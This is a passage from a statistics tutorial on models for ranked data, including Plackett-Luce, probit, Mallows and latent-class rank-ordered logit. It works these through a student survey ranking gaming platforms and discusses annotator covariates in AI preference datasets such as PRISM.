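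Hunter gives the exact condition, which goes back to Ford (1957), for a unique maximum to exist. However the analyst splits the options into two groups, someone must have ranked a member of the second group above a member of the first. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every option to every other. For instance, C need not have beaten A directly if C has beaten B and B has beaten A. When the condition holds, the MM algorithm reaches the maximum from any starting point.

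Full rankings make the condition easy to check. An option that someone puts first has beaten every other option on the list, so the condition holds if each option comes first at least once. The gaming data meet the condition, because even the GameBoy has two first places. This check applies to a model with one worth per platform and no covariates. Partial rankings fail the condition more often. In the NASCAR season, four drivers came last in every race they entered, so Hunter dropped them before fitting the model.

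Turner and colleagues avoid dropping anything by adding an imaginary option with a fixed worth. By default, each real option receives half a win and half a loss against it, which connects all the options and pulls their worths towards equality. Suppose A beats B in all 20 comparisons. Maximum likelihood gives infinite odds of A beating B, while the default setting gives odds of about 52 to 1. If each option instead receives a full win and a full loss, the odds fall to 28 to 1. The data show only that the odds are high, and the exact figure depends on the setting. With many rankings and no option that always wins or always loses, the added half-wins make little difference.

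A finite estimate can still be unreliable. Among the drivers Hunter lists, P. Jones had the highest estimated utility, although he entered only one race and finished fourth. His estimate was 4.15 with a standard error of 1.57, compared with 2.08 and 1.05 for Mark Martin, who competed in all 36 races. Martin's standard error is large for so many races because the utilities are estimated relative to a reference driver who raced only once. Choosing a different reference would change the standard errors even though the data stayed the same. Turner and colleagues recommend quasi standard errors, which give each option a measure of uncertainty that doesn't depend on the choice of reference.

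### Thurstone's model with correlated noise

Thurstone's normal distributions lead to a more flexible model, which economists call probit. Koyejo, in *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, writes it with the noise for all the options drawn together:

Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ, with εᵢ ~ N(0, Ω)

The matrix Ω contains the variances and covariances of the options' noise terms. The probability of a ranking is the probability that the utilities fall in that order.

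The covariances let similar options rise and fall together. Suppose students on average like the PlayStation, the PSP and the Xbox equally, and all three have the same noise variance. If the noise is independent, the Xbox takes each of the three places in a third of rankings. If the noise for the two Sony machines has a correlation of 0.8, the Xbox comes first in 43 percent of rankings, last in another 43 percent and between them in only 14 percent. Data on favourites alone would show the first 43 percent, but not whether the Xbox was popular or merely had no close rival. Full rankings distinguish these explanations because they also show how often the Xbox comes last.

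Probit is a good choice when the options fall into groups of similar items, or for predicting what happens if an option is removed. The normal distribution is also symmetric, so ranking from best to worst or from worst to best gives the same model with the signs reversed.

This model requires a lot of computation and has many parameters. The probability of an order has no simple formula, and for six options it is an integral over five dimensions. After fixing the zero and the unit of the utility scale, the model for six platforms has five utilities and 14 covariance parameters, while Plackett-Luce has only five parameters in all. With 91 rankings, estimates of most of those covariances would be very imprecise.

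Data augmentation is one way to avoid the integral. It treats each person's unobserved utilities as further unknowns and constrains them to fall in the order the person gave. *Application*, a textbook chapter on ranked choices, uses this method with independent noise on an experiment in which people ranked pairs of payoffs, one for themselves and one for another player. In the fitted utility, a dollar for the other player counts 15 percent as much as a dollar for oneself. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.52 dollars, so a purely selfish person would rank an option above one that pays them a dollar less about 68 percent of the time. The method stores a utility for every option in every ranking, and *Application* warns about the memory this uses.

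### The Mallows model

The Mallows model gives up utilities and describes the orders themselves. It assumes that there is one central order, r₀, and that other orders become less likely the further they are from it:

P(r) = φ^d(r, r₀) / Z

The distance d is usually the number of pairs of options ranked differently in the two orders. The parameter φ lies between 0 and 1. Near 0, almost everyone gives the central order, and at 1 all orders are equally likely. Z makes the probabilities sum to one, and for three options it equals (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²).

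If the central order is A, B, C and φ is 0.409, that order has a probability of 45 percent, as in the Plackett-Luce example. The orders A, C, B and B, A, C are each one swap away, so both get 18.4 percent. Plackett-Luce gives them 15.0 and 25.7 percent, because A's worth is twice B's while B's is three times C's, so people are more likely to swap A and B than B and C. The Mallows model cannot show that two neighbours in the central order are close and two others far apart. Turner and colleagues mention an extension with a separate dispersion parameter for each position, which can partly show these differences.

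The model suits questions about the order itself, such as what order a panel of judges agrees on and how closely the judges follow it. A Bayesian version can give the probability that an option belongs in the top ten. Ranking from best to worst or from worst to best makes no difference here either, because reversing both orders leaves the number of pairs on which they disagree unchanged. However, the model has no natural way to include the effect of price or ownership on an option's appeal.

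To fit the model, the analyst looks for the central order with the smallest total distance to the observed rankings. A computer can try all 720 orders of six platforms, but 20 options have more than 10¹⁸ orders, so the analyst needs approximate methods. A variant that measures distance by squared differences in rank is much easier to fit, because the best central order is the order of the average ranks. For the gaming data, that order is PC, Xbox, PlayStation, PSP, GameCube, GameBoy.

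Both the Mallows and the Plackett-Luce models extend to mixtures, in which different groups of people have different central orders or worths.

### Judging the fit

A log-likelihood means little without something to compare it with. McFadden's R² compares the fitted value ℓ with the value ℓ₀ of a baseline model:

R² = 1 − ℓ/ℓ₀

R² is 0 if the model does no better than the baseline and approaches 1 as the model comes closer to predicting every answer with certainty. The mlogit tutorial fits a model to the gaming data with ownership, weekly hours and age. The log-likelihood is −516.55 and the reported R² is 0.363, which implies a baseline log-likelihood of about −810.9.

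That baseline is wrong for rankings. The package's source code, which Yves Croissant documents in *Multinomial logit model*, uses each option's share of all 455 choices as its probability every time. The Xbox was chosen 89 times, so the baseline gives it a probability of 19.6 percent whether it is competing with five other platforms or only one. When only two platforms are left, random guessing would give each a probability of 50 percent, but the baseline gives the winner less than 20 percent. The formula is sensible for surveys in which everyone chooses once from the full list, but the package applies it unchanged to reshaped rankings.

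A natural baseline for rankings, and the one Stata's command uses, is that all 720 orders are equally likely. The log-likelihood of 91 random rankings is then 91 × ln(1/720) = −598.7, and the R² falls to 1 − 516.55/598.7 = 0.137. Under mlogit's baseline, a model that ranked the platforms at random would have an R² of 0.26. The package reached version 2.0-0 in 2026, according to Croissant's *Multinomial Logit Models*, so users may want to check which baseline their version applies.

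The same mistake inflates the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the gap between the two log-likelihoods. The tutorial prints 588.7, while the comparison with random ranking gives 164.3 for 16 parameters. A value of 164.3 is still far more than chance would produce, so the model predicts the rankings better than guessing, but by much less than the printed figure suggests.

The table of frequencies at the top of the output is also easy to misread as shares of first places. Because each ranking now counts as five choices, the figures show how often students ranked a platform above last place, and none can exceed 20 percent. The Xbox therefore has 19.6 percent and the PC only 17.4 percent, although more than twice as many students ranked the PC first.

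Average probabilities are easier to interpret than R². Dividing the log-likelihood, −516.55, by the 91 students and taking the exponential gives 1/292, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to their actual rankings. Random guessing gives 1/720, so the model makes the observed rankings about two and a half times as likely on average. Some of that gain comes from the overall popularity of the platforms. Comparing the model with a baseline that has only one worth per platform would show how much ownership, hours and age add. With 16 parameters and 91 students, it is also worth testing the model on students left out of the fitting, because extra parameters always improve the fit to the data used to estimate them.

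The analyst can find where a model goes wrong, which none of these figures shows, by comparing the predicted and actual numbers of students who put each item in each place. The PC received 39 of 90 first places, or 43 percent. If that were its share of the total worth, the Plackett-Luce model would put it last in at most 0.9 percent of rankings, which is less than one student, but 11 students put it last. To predict that many last places, the model would have to lower the PC's share to about 20 percent, and it would then predict only 18 first places. No single worth for the PC can match both counts, so a model of these rankings has to let the PC's utility differ from one student to another.

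## Letting age, hours of use and ownership enter the model

A model with one worth per platform misses variation between students. Some of that variation may be related to the students' age, how many hours a week they played and which platforms they owned, all of which the survey measured. These covariates enter the model through the systematic utility V, in a way that depends on whether they describe the student, the platform or the combination of the two.

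### Why age cannot have a single coefficient

Suppose we add age to every utility with one common coefficient δ, so that Vᵢⱼ = αⱼ + δ·ageᵢ, where αⱼ is the baseline utility of platform j. The probability that student i ranks platform j first is then

exp(αⱼ + δ·ageᵢ) / Σₗ exp(αₗ + δ·ageᵢ) = exp(αⱼ) / Σₗ exp(αₗ)

The factor exp(δ·ageᵢ) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, as it does for second place, third place and so on. Every value of δ therefore gives the same likelihood, and we could not estimate δ even with unlimited data. With a common coefficient, each year of age changes all six utilities by the same amount, and a ranking depends only on the differences between them.

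Age can affect a ranking only if it raises some utilities more than others, so each platform needs its own coefficient δⱼ. Adding the same number to all six coefficients would again change nothing, so we set the coefficient of the reference platform, the PC, to zero. Each of the other five then measures how much the utility gap between that platform and the PC changes with each year of age.

Ownership doesn't cancel, because a student can own a PlayStation and no Xbox. The term γ·ownᵢⱼ raises only the utilities of the platforms that the student owns, so one coefficient is enough. Using one coefficient assumes that owning a platform raises its utility by the same amount, whether it is a GameCube or a PC. An analyst could estimate a separate effect for each platform, but only eight students owned a GameCube, which leaves little data to estimate that platform's effect.

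Features such as price describe only the platform. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) presents a version of the Plackett-Luce model in which each option has its own covariates. These covariates don't cancel either, but if everyone faces the same prices, a model with a free baseline for each platform cannot separate the effect of price from those baselines. Replacing the baselines with a few features makes more sense when there are hundreds of options.

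Multiplying a characteristic of the person by a feature of the option also saves coefficients. To find out whether older students dislike handheld devices, we could multiply age by an indicator that is 1 for the PSP and the GameBoy and 0 for the rest. This takes one coefficient instead of five, but it misses any effect of age unrelated to portability.

### The fitted coefficients

The model that mlogit fits to the gaming data is

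Vᵢⱼ = αⱼ + γ·ownᵢⱼ + βⱼ·hoursᵢ + δⱼ·ageᵢ

The model has 16 parameters: five baselines, one ownership effect, five effects of hours of use and five of age. The ownership coefficient is 0.963 (standard error 0.190). The table gives the others, with standard errors in brackets.

| Platform | Baseline | Weekly hours | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC (reference) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PlayStation | 2.279 (1.607) | −0.129 (0.045) | −0.067 (0.079) |
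| Xbox | 2.734 (1.536) | −0.173 (0.046) | −0.067 (0.075) |
| GameCube | 1.404 (1.603) | −0.187 (0.051) | −0.068 (0.078) |
| PSP | 2.584 (1.621) | −0.234 (0.049) | −0.089 (0.079) |
| GameBoy | 1.570 (1.600) | −0.236 (0.052) | −0.074 (0.079) |

Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds multiplier. Owning a platform multiplies its odds against any other platform by 2.6 (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 3.8). Each extra weekly hour of play multiplies the odds of the PlayStation over the PC by 0.88 and of the GameBoy over the PC by 0.79. All five effects of hours are statistically significant, but none of the effects of age are, and the largest age effect is only 1.1 times its standard error.

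In the model, the chance that a student ranks the PlayStation above the PC falls quickly as weekly hours of play rise. For a 20-year-old who owns a PC and no console, it is 49 percent if they never play, 37 percent if they play four hours a week and 21 percent if they play ten.

The two handhelds have the most negative coefficients for hours. People who play a lot may have less use for a small screen, and a single coefficient for hours multiplied by portability might capture much of this pattern. But we suggest that coefficient after seeing the results, so a fair test would need new data.

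### Choosing another reference

If we use the PlayStation as the reference instead, we subtract its coefficient from every coefficient in the same column. The effects of hours become:

| Platform | PC as reference | PlayStation as reference |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 0 | 0.129 |
| PlayStation | −0.129 | 0 |
| Xbox | −0.173 | −0.044 |
| GameCube | −0.187 | −0.058 |
| PSP | −0.234 | −0.104 |
| GameBoy | −0.236 | −0.106 |

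The baselines and the effects of age change in the same way, while the ownership coefficient stays at 0.963 because all six platforms share it. The predictions stay the same because, for each student, the new reference adds the same amount to all six utilities, and we have already seen that such amounts cancel. For example, the GameCube's hours coefficient is 0.014 below the Xbox's in both columns, so an extra hour has the same effect on the odds between them with either reference.

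The significance tests do change with the reference, because each coefficient compares a platform with the reference. With the PC as the reference, the Xbox coefficient measures how hours affect the choice between an Xbox and a PC. With the PlayStation as the reference, it measures how they affect the choice between an Xbox and a PlayStation, and the estimated effect is only a quarter as large. To test whether hours matter at all, the analyst can fit the model with and without all five hours coefficients and compare the log-likelihoods. The result is the same for every reference.

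### The first student's ranking, place by place

The first student in the file was 33, played two hours a week and owned a PlayStation and a PC. Using the unrounded coefficients, the systematic utility of the PlayStation is

2.279 + 0.963 − 2 × 0.129 − 33 × 0.067 = 0.77

and its worth is e^0.77, or 2.16. The PC has only the ownership effect, 0.963, which gives it the highest worth of the six, 2.62. The probability of the student's ranking, which put the GameBoy last, is the product of five choices:

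| Place | Platform | Its worth | Total worth still available | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PlayStation | 2.165 | 7.003 | 0.309 |
| 2 | Xbox | 1.207 | 4.838 | 0.249 |
| 3 | PSP | 0.445 | 3.631 | 0.123 |
| 4 | PC | 2.621 | 3.186 | 0.822 |
| 5 | GameCube | 0.301 | 0.566 | 0.532 |

The product is about 0.0041, or one in 242, compared with 0.0014 for a random order. The third place lowers the probability most, because the PC, still unranked, had a 72 percent chance of being chosen there, but the student chose the PSP, which they did not own. Under the model, the most likely order for this student starts with the PC and keeps the other five platforms in the same sequence. Its probability is only 2.4 percent, because the total is spread over 720 possible orders.

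Milanović fitted the same model without age. With those coefficients, the student's ranking has a probability of about 0.012, almost three times as high as with age included, and the PlayStation replaces the PC as the most likely favourite. So the age coefficients, none of which is statistically significant, make the model much worse at predicting this student's answer, because the student is much older than most of the sample. The two sets of baselines differ by about 20 times the age coefficient for every platform, which suggests that the average student was about 20. A small error in an age coefficient hardly affects predictions at that age, but it is multiplied by 13 for someone aged 33.

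### What the coefficients can tell us

The same comparison explains the large standard errors of the baselines. When the model includes age, a baseline describes a student aged zero who never plays and owns none of the platforms. The Xbox's baseline has a standard error of 1.54 with age in the model and 0.29 without it. Subtracting the average age before fitting would make the baselines refer to a student of average age, without changing any prediction.

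These data are too imprecise to rule out an effect of age. The 95 percent interval for the PlayStation's age coefficient runs from −0.22 to 0.09, so being ten years older could multiply the odds of preferring the PlayStation to the PC by anything from 0.11 to 2.4. A sample of students, most of them probably within a few years of each other in age, cannot narrow this range much. The five insignificant results are not independent evidence either, because they all compare a console with the same PC. A survey that included teenagers and 50-year-olds could estimate the effect far more precisely. However, older people also grew up with different machines, so the survey would not show whether their tastes came from their age or their generation.

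The effect of hours is clearer in the data but still hard to interpret. According to Milanović, the women in the sample played 1.3 hours a week on average, so the men must have averaged about 4.8. If men and women also differ in which platforms they like, the coefficients for hours partly reflect that difference. The public file has no gender variable, so readers cannot use it to check this.

A later survey also gives reason for caution about the earlier estimates, which suggested that heavy players prefer the PC. In 2017 Milanović asked 122 people to rank six platforms, adding the smartphone and the Wii and dropping the GameCube. In the rank-ordered logit, the effects of hours relative to the PC were all small, between −0.05 and 0.01, while the ownership coefficient was 1.17, a little higher than before. This was not an exact replication, because the options, the machines and the mix of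 respondents had all changed in ten years.

### Does owning a platform make people like it?

A student who owns a PlayStation may rank it higher because they know its games. But they may also have bought it because they already liked it. Milanović, following Fok and colleagues, mentions this reverse causation and adds that people who own many games for one console have a reason to stay with the brand.

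Selection alone could produce a coefficient of this size. Suppose half the students are PlayStation fans, whose utility for the PlayStation is 1 higher than for the Xbox, and for the other half it is 1 lower. Sixty percent of the fans and 10 percent of the others own a PlayStation, and owning one does not change anyone's taste. Owners then rank the PlayStation above the Xbox 67 percent of the time and non-owners 41 percent. The odds differ by a factor of 2.8, which corresponds to an ownership coefficient of 1.05, slightly more than the 0.963 in the real data.

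Ownership helps predict how a new student will rank the platforms, whatever the reason for the association. But a company that plans to give PlayStations away needs to know the reason. If the ownership coefficient comes entirely from selection, with students buying the platforms they already prefer, a free PlayStation will not change how anyone ranks it.

Reverse causation may be less of a problem for the PC. Most students owned one, and many probably bought it for their studies, so owning a PC is weaker evidence of a liking for PC games. But only 11 students did not own one, which is too few to estimate a separate ownership coefficient for the PC precisely.

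Better evidence would require a different design. Researchers could survey the same people before and after they buy a platform, or ask who received theirs as a gift. Lending platforms to randomly chosen students would be more convincing still, because tastes could not determine who gets which platform.

### When a covariate changes the noise

Weekly hours could also affect how consistently students answer. Someone who plays every day has probably tried most of the platforms, while someone who never plays may barely distinguish a PSP from a GameBoy. To allow for this, we let the spread of the random part depend on hours:

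Uᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ + σᵢεᵢⱼ, with σᵢ = exp(−κ·hoursᵢ)

Dividing the utilities by σᵢ leaves the ranking unchanged and gives the usual model with all systematic utilities multiplied by exp(κ·hoursᵢ). If κ is 0.1, a utility gap of 0.4 between two platforms for a student who never plays becomes 1.09 for one who plays ten hours a week. The probability of ranking the better-liked platform higher rises from 60 to 75 percent, although the two students have the same tastes.

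Less noise in people's answers would widen every gap between utilities in proportion, but it could not change which of two items has the higher utility. In the fitted model, for the 20-year-old who owns only a PC, the gap between the highest and lowest utility grows from 1.35 with no play to 3.22 with ten hours a week, as it would if heavy players answered more consistently. But the chance of ranking the Xbox above the PC falls from 61 to 22 percent. Noise alone could not move that chance across 50 percent, so if these estimates are right, at least some of the effect of hours is a difference in taste.

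Estimating κ and the five taste effects of hours together is difficult because both let the gaps between platforms change with hours. Much of the information for separating them has to come from other covariates, such as ownership. If heavy players answer with less noise, their ownership effect should be larger by the same factor as the other gaps. But heavy players might instead care more about the machines they own, which would also enlarge their ownership effect and make the estimate of κ misleading.

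Castelein and colleagues include a similar noise parameter in their utility model but don't tie it to measured covariates, so making it depend on hours would extend their model. In their model, each person moves through unobserved phases, for instance answering at random while learning the task, then by preference, then at random again when tired. Milanović uses hours in a related way, to predict how many places a student can fill by preference.

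Castelein and colleagues come closest to measuring an influence on noise with a Dutch experiment in which people chose between two meals 18 times. One group of 1,206 people saw each meal labelled as healthy, neutral or unhealthy. A second group of 1,154 saw calories, saturated fat and sodium, with an explanation of what levels are healthy, and a third group of 1,185 saw the same figures without the explanation. An estimated 17 percent of the first group started out answering at random, compared with 22 percent of the second and 27 percent of the third.

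Castelein and colleagues take this as a sign that health information reduces the need for learning. The evidence is weaker than the steady rise suggests, because the standard errors are two to three percentage points. The first and third groups differ by ten points, which is more than chance would usually produce, but their meals were also described differently. The second and third groups differ only in the explanation, and the gap between them is 5.5 points, with a standard error of about 4.5.

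Ignoring noise in people's answers can distort the estimates of their preferences. In one simulation, 20 percent of people answered at random from the start, and others began to do so later from fatigue. An ordinary logit model estimated a preference of 1.00 as 0.76, while the model with phases recovered the true value.

### Splitting the sample with a tree

The rank-ordered logit assumes that every extra hour has the same effect, whether it is the second or the twentieth. A Plackett-Luce tree drops this assumption. It divides people into groups by their covariates and estimates a separate set of worths for each group. Turner and colleagues describe the procedure in four steps:

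1. Fit one Plackett-Luce model to all the rankings.
2. For each covariate, test whether the worths are stable across its values.
3. If they are not, split the sample on the covariate with the strongest instability, at the cutpoint that improves the fit most.
4. Repeat this within each group until there is no significant instability or the groups become too small.

The test in the second step uses the slope of the log-likelihood. At the fitted worths, the slopes for all the rankings add up to zero, but some rankings pull the PC's worth up and others pull it down. We order the students from fewest weekly hours to most and keep a running total of their slopes. If hours do not matter, the total fluctuates around zero. If light players pull the PC's worth down and heavy players pull it up, the total falls steadily through the first half and then climbs back to zero.

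Turner and colleagues apply the method to a trial of ten bean varieties in Nicaragua. Each farmer grew three of them, named the best and the worst, and compared each with the local variety. The tree splits first on maximum night-time temperature, at 18.7 °C. Where nights were warmer, farmers liked INTA Sequia best. Where they were cooler, the tree splits again by season. INTA Rojo came first in the early season of 2016 and the local variety in the others. A single ranking of the beans would have hidden these differences from anyone advising farmers on what to plant.

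The early-season group has only 47 of the 842 records, just above the analysts' minimum of 5 percent, and the tree estimates ten free worths from them. INTA Rojo's lead over the local variety in that group was also small. Turner and colleagues warn that trees can be quite unstable, especially with many covariates, and suggest averaging over many trees for a more robust result.

For the 91 gaming students, even one split would leave two small groups, with five worths to estimate in each. A tree also handles ownership less naturally than the logit does, because it can separate PlayStation owners from everyone else but has no single coefficient for owning the platform being ranked. A split doesn't necessarily show that tastes differ, either. If light players' rankings are noisier, their estimated worths will lie closer together even when they like the same platforms as everyone else.

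### Annotators' backgrounds in AI preference data

The PRISM dataset, which *PRISM-X* (2026) uses for experiments on personalised models, records the age of people who compare AI outputs and their experience with language models. Its 1,500 participants from 75 countries first answered a survey about their background, values and use of language models. One participant, whose profile is reproduced in *Drift* (2025), is a woman aged 45 to 54 who uses language models every day. Participants then wrote prompts and rated responses from up to four of 21 language models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers stored these ratings as scores from 1 to 100, which can be sorted to rank the responses.

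An annotator's age cancels here just as a student's does. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that such user-level information is constant across preference pairs. One solution is to treat the 21 language models as the options and estimate 20 coefficients for age, one for each model except the reference. Another is to multiply age by features of the responses. The paper labels responses for features that include sycophantic traits, meaning excessive flattery and agreement. A coefficient on age multiplied by one of these traits would show whether older people mind that trait more.

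PRISM's design limits what the 20 coefficients can show. After the opening turn, the highest-rated model stays for the rest of the conversation, and the participant rates two further responses from it at each turn. Both responses share a model and an annotator, so any term that depends only on model and annotator cancels. Only the opening turns, one in each of the 8,011 conversations, can show whether age affects which model people prefer. Ten demographic variables would also require 200 coefficients, about ten of which would appear significant at the 5 percent level even if demographics had no effect.

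In related annotation tasks, demographics seem to explain some of the disagreement between people, but often not much. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, reports that gender, race, age and political orientation influence judgments, especially on socially sensitive subjects such as toxicity. For tasks such as judging word similarity, demographics do not consistently explain disagreement, and adding them to a model may help little. The survey also warns against inferring an individual's answers from their group.

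*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) examines whether language models agree with some groups of annotators more than others. Logistic regressions gave probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55, and the direction of the differences varied between datasets. In one set of judgments about offensiveness, the models agreed more with white annotators and less with college-educated ones. These results don't measure how much the annotators' preferences differ, since a model can agree equally often with two groups that disagree with each other.

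Even a large group effect leaves most of the disagreement within groups. Suppose that 60 percent of younger annotators and 40 percent of older ones prefer response A to response B, and the groups are equally large. The odds of preferring A differ by a factor of 2.25, not far below the effect of owning a gaming platform. Two people from the same group still disagree 48 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for people from different groups. Age accounts for 4 percent of the variance in the answers.

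PRISM can't provide real values for these figures because the person who starts a conversation is also the one who rates it, as *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) points out. If older and younger participants give different ratings, they may have different tastes or may have asked about different things. Telling these explanations apart requires several people to rate the same responses. *Same Words, Different Judgments* collected about nine ratings for each of 200 PRISM responses in every format it compared, such as text and speech. Nine people are enough to show disagreement about a response but too few to divide by age, gender and country.

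Some disagreement within a group is also noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in PRISM where the same person rated the same response to the same prompt twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. The researchers looked only for differences of at least 15 points, so the 44 cases do not show how common such differences are. *Beyond Consensus* cites an experiment on four language tasks in which annotators were inconsistent about 25 percent of the time. If that inconsistency comes from a new random draw each time someone answers, two people with identical utilities would also disagree 25 percent of the time, and no covariate describing the annotators could explain their disagreement.

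Asking people what they value may explain more of the differences between them than demographics do. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, paired contested prompts with explicit criteria for judging the responses, derived from what participants said they valued. Scores based on these criteria predicted held-out human rankings. An analyst could treat each criterion as a feature of the response and let its weight vary from person to person. However, *Drift* cautions that the profiles people give in PRISM may not match the preferences they show when they rate responses.

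## Checking whether people could rank all the options

The gaming coefficients in the previous section are based on the assumption that every student ranked all six platforms by preference. If some students knew only their favourites and ranked the rest at random, the estimated effects of ownership and hours are closer to zero than they should be.

Suppose owning a platform raises its utility by 1.78, and a student has two platforms left to rank that are equally appealing except that the student owns one. A student who ranks by preference puts the owned one higher 86 percent of the time. If half the students choose at random instead, the overall share falls to 68 percent, and a model that treats every answer as a real preference estimates an ownership effect of 0.74.

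Vijfvinkel simulated this problem with 1,000 respondents ranking four options. Thirty percent could identify only their first choice, another 30 percent their first two, and 40 percent could rank all four. The true value of one coefficient was −0.75, but the full-ranking model estimated it at −0.32 on average over 1,000 repetitions. A model using only the top choices gave −0.76, partly because everyone in the simulation could name a favourite.

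### Comparing top choices with full rankings

The simplest check is to fit the same model separately to the top choices and to the full rankings, then test whether the estimates differ by more than would be expected by chance.

We have already seen the ownership effect in the gaming data fall from 1.78 to 0.96, with standard errors of 0.39 and 0.19. If the ranking model is right, the full rankings give the more efficient estimate, and the variance of the gap is the difference between the two variances. The standard error of the gap is therefore

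√(0.39² − 0.19²) = 0.34

The gap of 0.82 is 2.4 times as large, which would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time. This comparison is a Hausman test. A stricter version tests all 11 coefficients together (Milanović's model leaves out age), because checking them one by one gives a fair chance of finding one that has moved through luck alone.

Fitting the model to the top two places, then the top three, and so on shows where the estimates start to shrink. If they drop suddenly when the fourth place is added, that would suggest that most students could rank only three platforms.

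### Letting consistency change from place to place

Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, keep a single set of preferences but let people apply them less consistently further down the list. Each place j has its own multiplier λⱼ on the systematic utilities:

P(r) = ∏ⱼ exp(λⱼV(rⱼ)) / Σₗ exp(λⱼV(l))

The sum runs over the options still available for place j, and λ₁ is fixed at 1 to set the unit. If λ₃ is 0.5, a utility gap counts for half as much in third place as in first. If λ₃ is 0, people fill third place at random.

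The test compares the log-likelihood of this model with that of the ordinary ranking model, in which every λ equals 1. Ranking six platforms involves five choices, which leaves four free multipliers, so the difference in log-likelihood is significant at the 5 percent level if twice its value exceeds 9.49. A less restrictive test estimates separate coefficients for each choice. With 11 coefficients and five choices, this adds 44 parameters, far too many for 91 students.

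Castelein and colleagues object that the Hausman and Ruud model assumes everyone becomes less consistent at the same point in the ranking. If some students can rank everything and others only their favourite, a single multiplier describes neither group. With half the students guessing, as in the coin-tossing example, a utility gap of 1.78 shrinks to 42 percent of its size, while a gap of 0.4 shrinks to 50 percent. No single value of λ fits both gaps, so the preference estimates remain biased.

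### A class for every ranking ability

The latent-class rank-ordered logit that Fok and colleagues introduced lets the number of reliable places differ between people. It sorts respondents into classes by ranking ability, which the analyst does not observe. The probability of a ranking r from a person in class k, who fills k places by preference, is

P(r | k) = [∏ⱼ w(rⱼ) / Sⱼ] × 1/(J − k)!, for j = 1 to k

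The product is the usual Plackett-Luce formula, cut off after k places. The last factor is 1/(J − k)! because the remaining J − k options have (J − k)! possible orders, all equally likely when a person guesses. For k = 0 the product equals 1 and every ranking has probability 1/J!.

If pₖ is the share of people in class k, the probability of a ranking from someone whose ability we do not know is the weighted sum

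P(r) = Σₖ pₖ P(r | k), for k = 0 to J − 1

The classes stop at J − 1 because someone who can fill the first J − 1 places has only one option left for the last. The analyst estimates the utilities and the class shares together by maximum likelihood. To keep the shares positive and summing to one, the software usually computes each as exp(θₖ) divided by the sum of these exponentials, with one θ fixed at zero.

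Suppose A, B and C have worths of 6, 3 and 1, as in the earlier example, and that 20 percent of people cannot rank them at all, 30 percent can name only a favourite and 50 percent can rank all three.

| Order | Ability 0 | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 16.7% | 30.0% | 45.0% | 34.8% |
| C, B, A | 16.7% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 6.5% |

Bayes' rule then gives a 51 percent chance that someone who answered C, B, A was guessing throughout, compared with 10 percent for someone who answered A, B, C. The model therefore assigns a higher probability of guessing to a person with an unusual ranking, even though that person may simply like C best. As a result, its estimates of ranking ability partly reflect differences in taste.

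The formula also assumes that people who cannot rank the remaining options put them in random order. If they instead copy the order printed on the questionnaire, the analyst should replace 1/(J − k)! with 1 when the remaining options appear in the printed order and with 0 when they do not.

In Vijfvinkel's simulation where some people guessed the lower places in their rankings, the latent-class model recovered the coefficient (−0.76) and, to within about a percentage point on average, the share of people with each level of ranking ability. Its typical error for the coefficient was 0.04, compared with 0.05 for a model using only top choices. When Vijfvinkel varied the shares, the full-ranking model did better than the top-choice model only if a large majority of people could rank every option.

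### The two gaming surveys

Milanović fitted all three models to the original gaming data, dated 2007 in her tables, and to her 2017 survey. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | 2007 survey | 2017 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Can rank none | 23% | 32% |
| One | 21% | 17% |
| Two | 6% | 16% |
| Three | 7% | 3% |
| Four | 0% | 30% |
| All | 43% | 2% |
| Ownership effect, top choices | 1.78 (0.39) | 1.87 (0.29) |
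| Ownership effect, full rankings | 0.96 (0.19) | 1.17 (0.14) |
| Ownership effect, latent classes | 1.72 (0.37) | 4.02 (1.14) |
| Likelihood ratio against top-choice model | 109.60 | 86.55 |
| Likelihood ratio against full-ranking model | 35.38 | 64.58 |

To compare the top-choice model with the others, Milanović treats it as a model of the whole ranking in which everyone has an ability of one, meaning that they choose a favourite and fill the lower places at random. The statistic of 109.60 is evidence against this model. The statistic of 35.38 is evidence against the opposite assumption, that everyone filled all six places by preference. Dropping the class of people who cannot rank anything gives a statistic of 15.03. Milanović could drop the classes for two, three and four places with almost no loss of fit (the statistic is 1.54 in her table and 1.85 in her text). This leaves 21 percent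 who cannot rank, 27 percent who can name only a favourite and 52 percent who can rank everything.

Ordinary chi-squared critical values do not apply to these tests because the full-ranking model sets five of the shares to exactly zero, the lowest value a share can take. When a true share is zero, the best-fitting value would be negative in about half of all samples. The estimate is then zero and adds nothing to the statistic. In the simplest case, with one share, the 5 percent critical value is 2.71 instead of 3.84. The ordinary value for five restrictions, 11.07, is therefore too high, and 35.38 is still far above it. If a statistic is close to the critical value, the analyst can simulate many datasets from the simpler model, fit both models to each, and count how often the statistic is at least as large as the one observed.

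The latent-class estimate of 1.72 for the effect of ownership is close to the top-choice estimate of 1.78, but the two don't confirm each other. If 23 percent of students guessed even their first choice, as the latent-class model estimates, the top choices should also understate the effect. For a student who owns one of six otherwise equally liked platforms, a true effect of 1.72 would appear in the top choices as about 1.39. The observed 1.78 is only one standard error higher, so the data don't contradict the model, but they also don't support its estimate of how many students guessed.

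The latent-class model also loses most of the precision that the full rankings seemed to provide. In their 2007 working paper, Fok and colleagues report a clear gain in efficiency over top choices alone, but in the gaming data the standard error for ownership falls only from 0.39 to 0.37, and the one for the GameCube's baseline rises from 0.61 to 1.61. The comparison slightly favors the top-choice model, whose standard errors are smaller partly because it assumes that nobody guesses. Still, the findings about hours of play become much less certain. All five effects of hours were more than twice their standard errors in the full-ranking model, but only those for the Xbox and the PSP are in the latent-class model. The GameCube's effect shrinks from −0.19 to −0.01.

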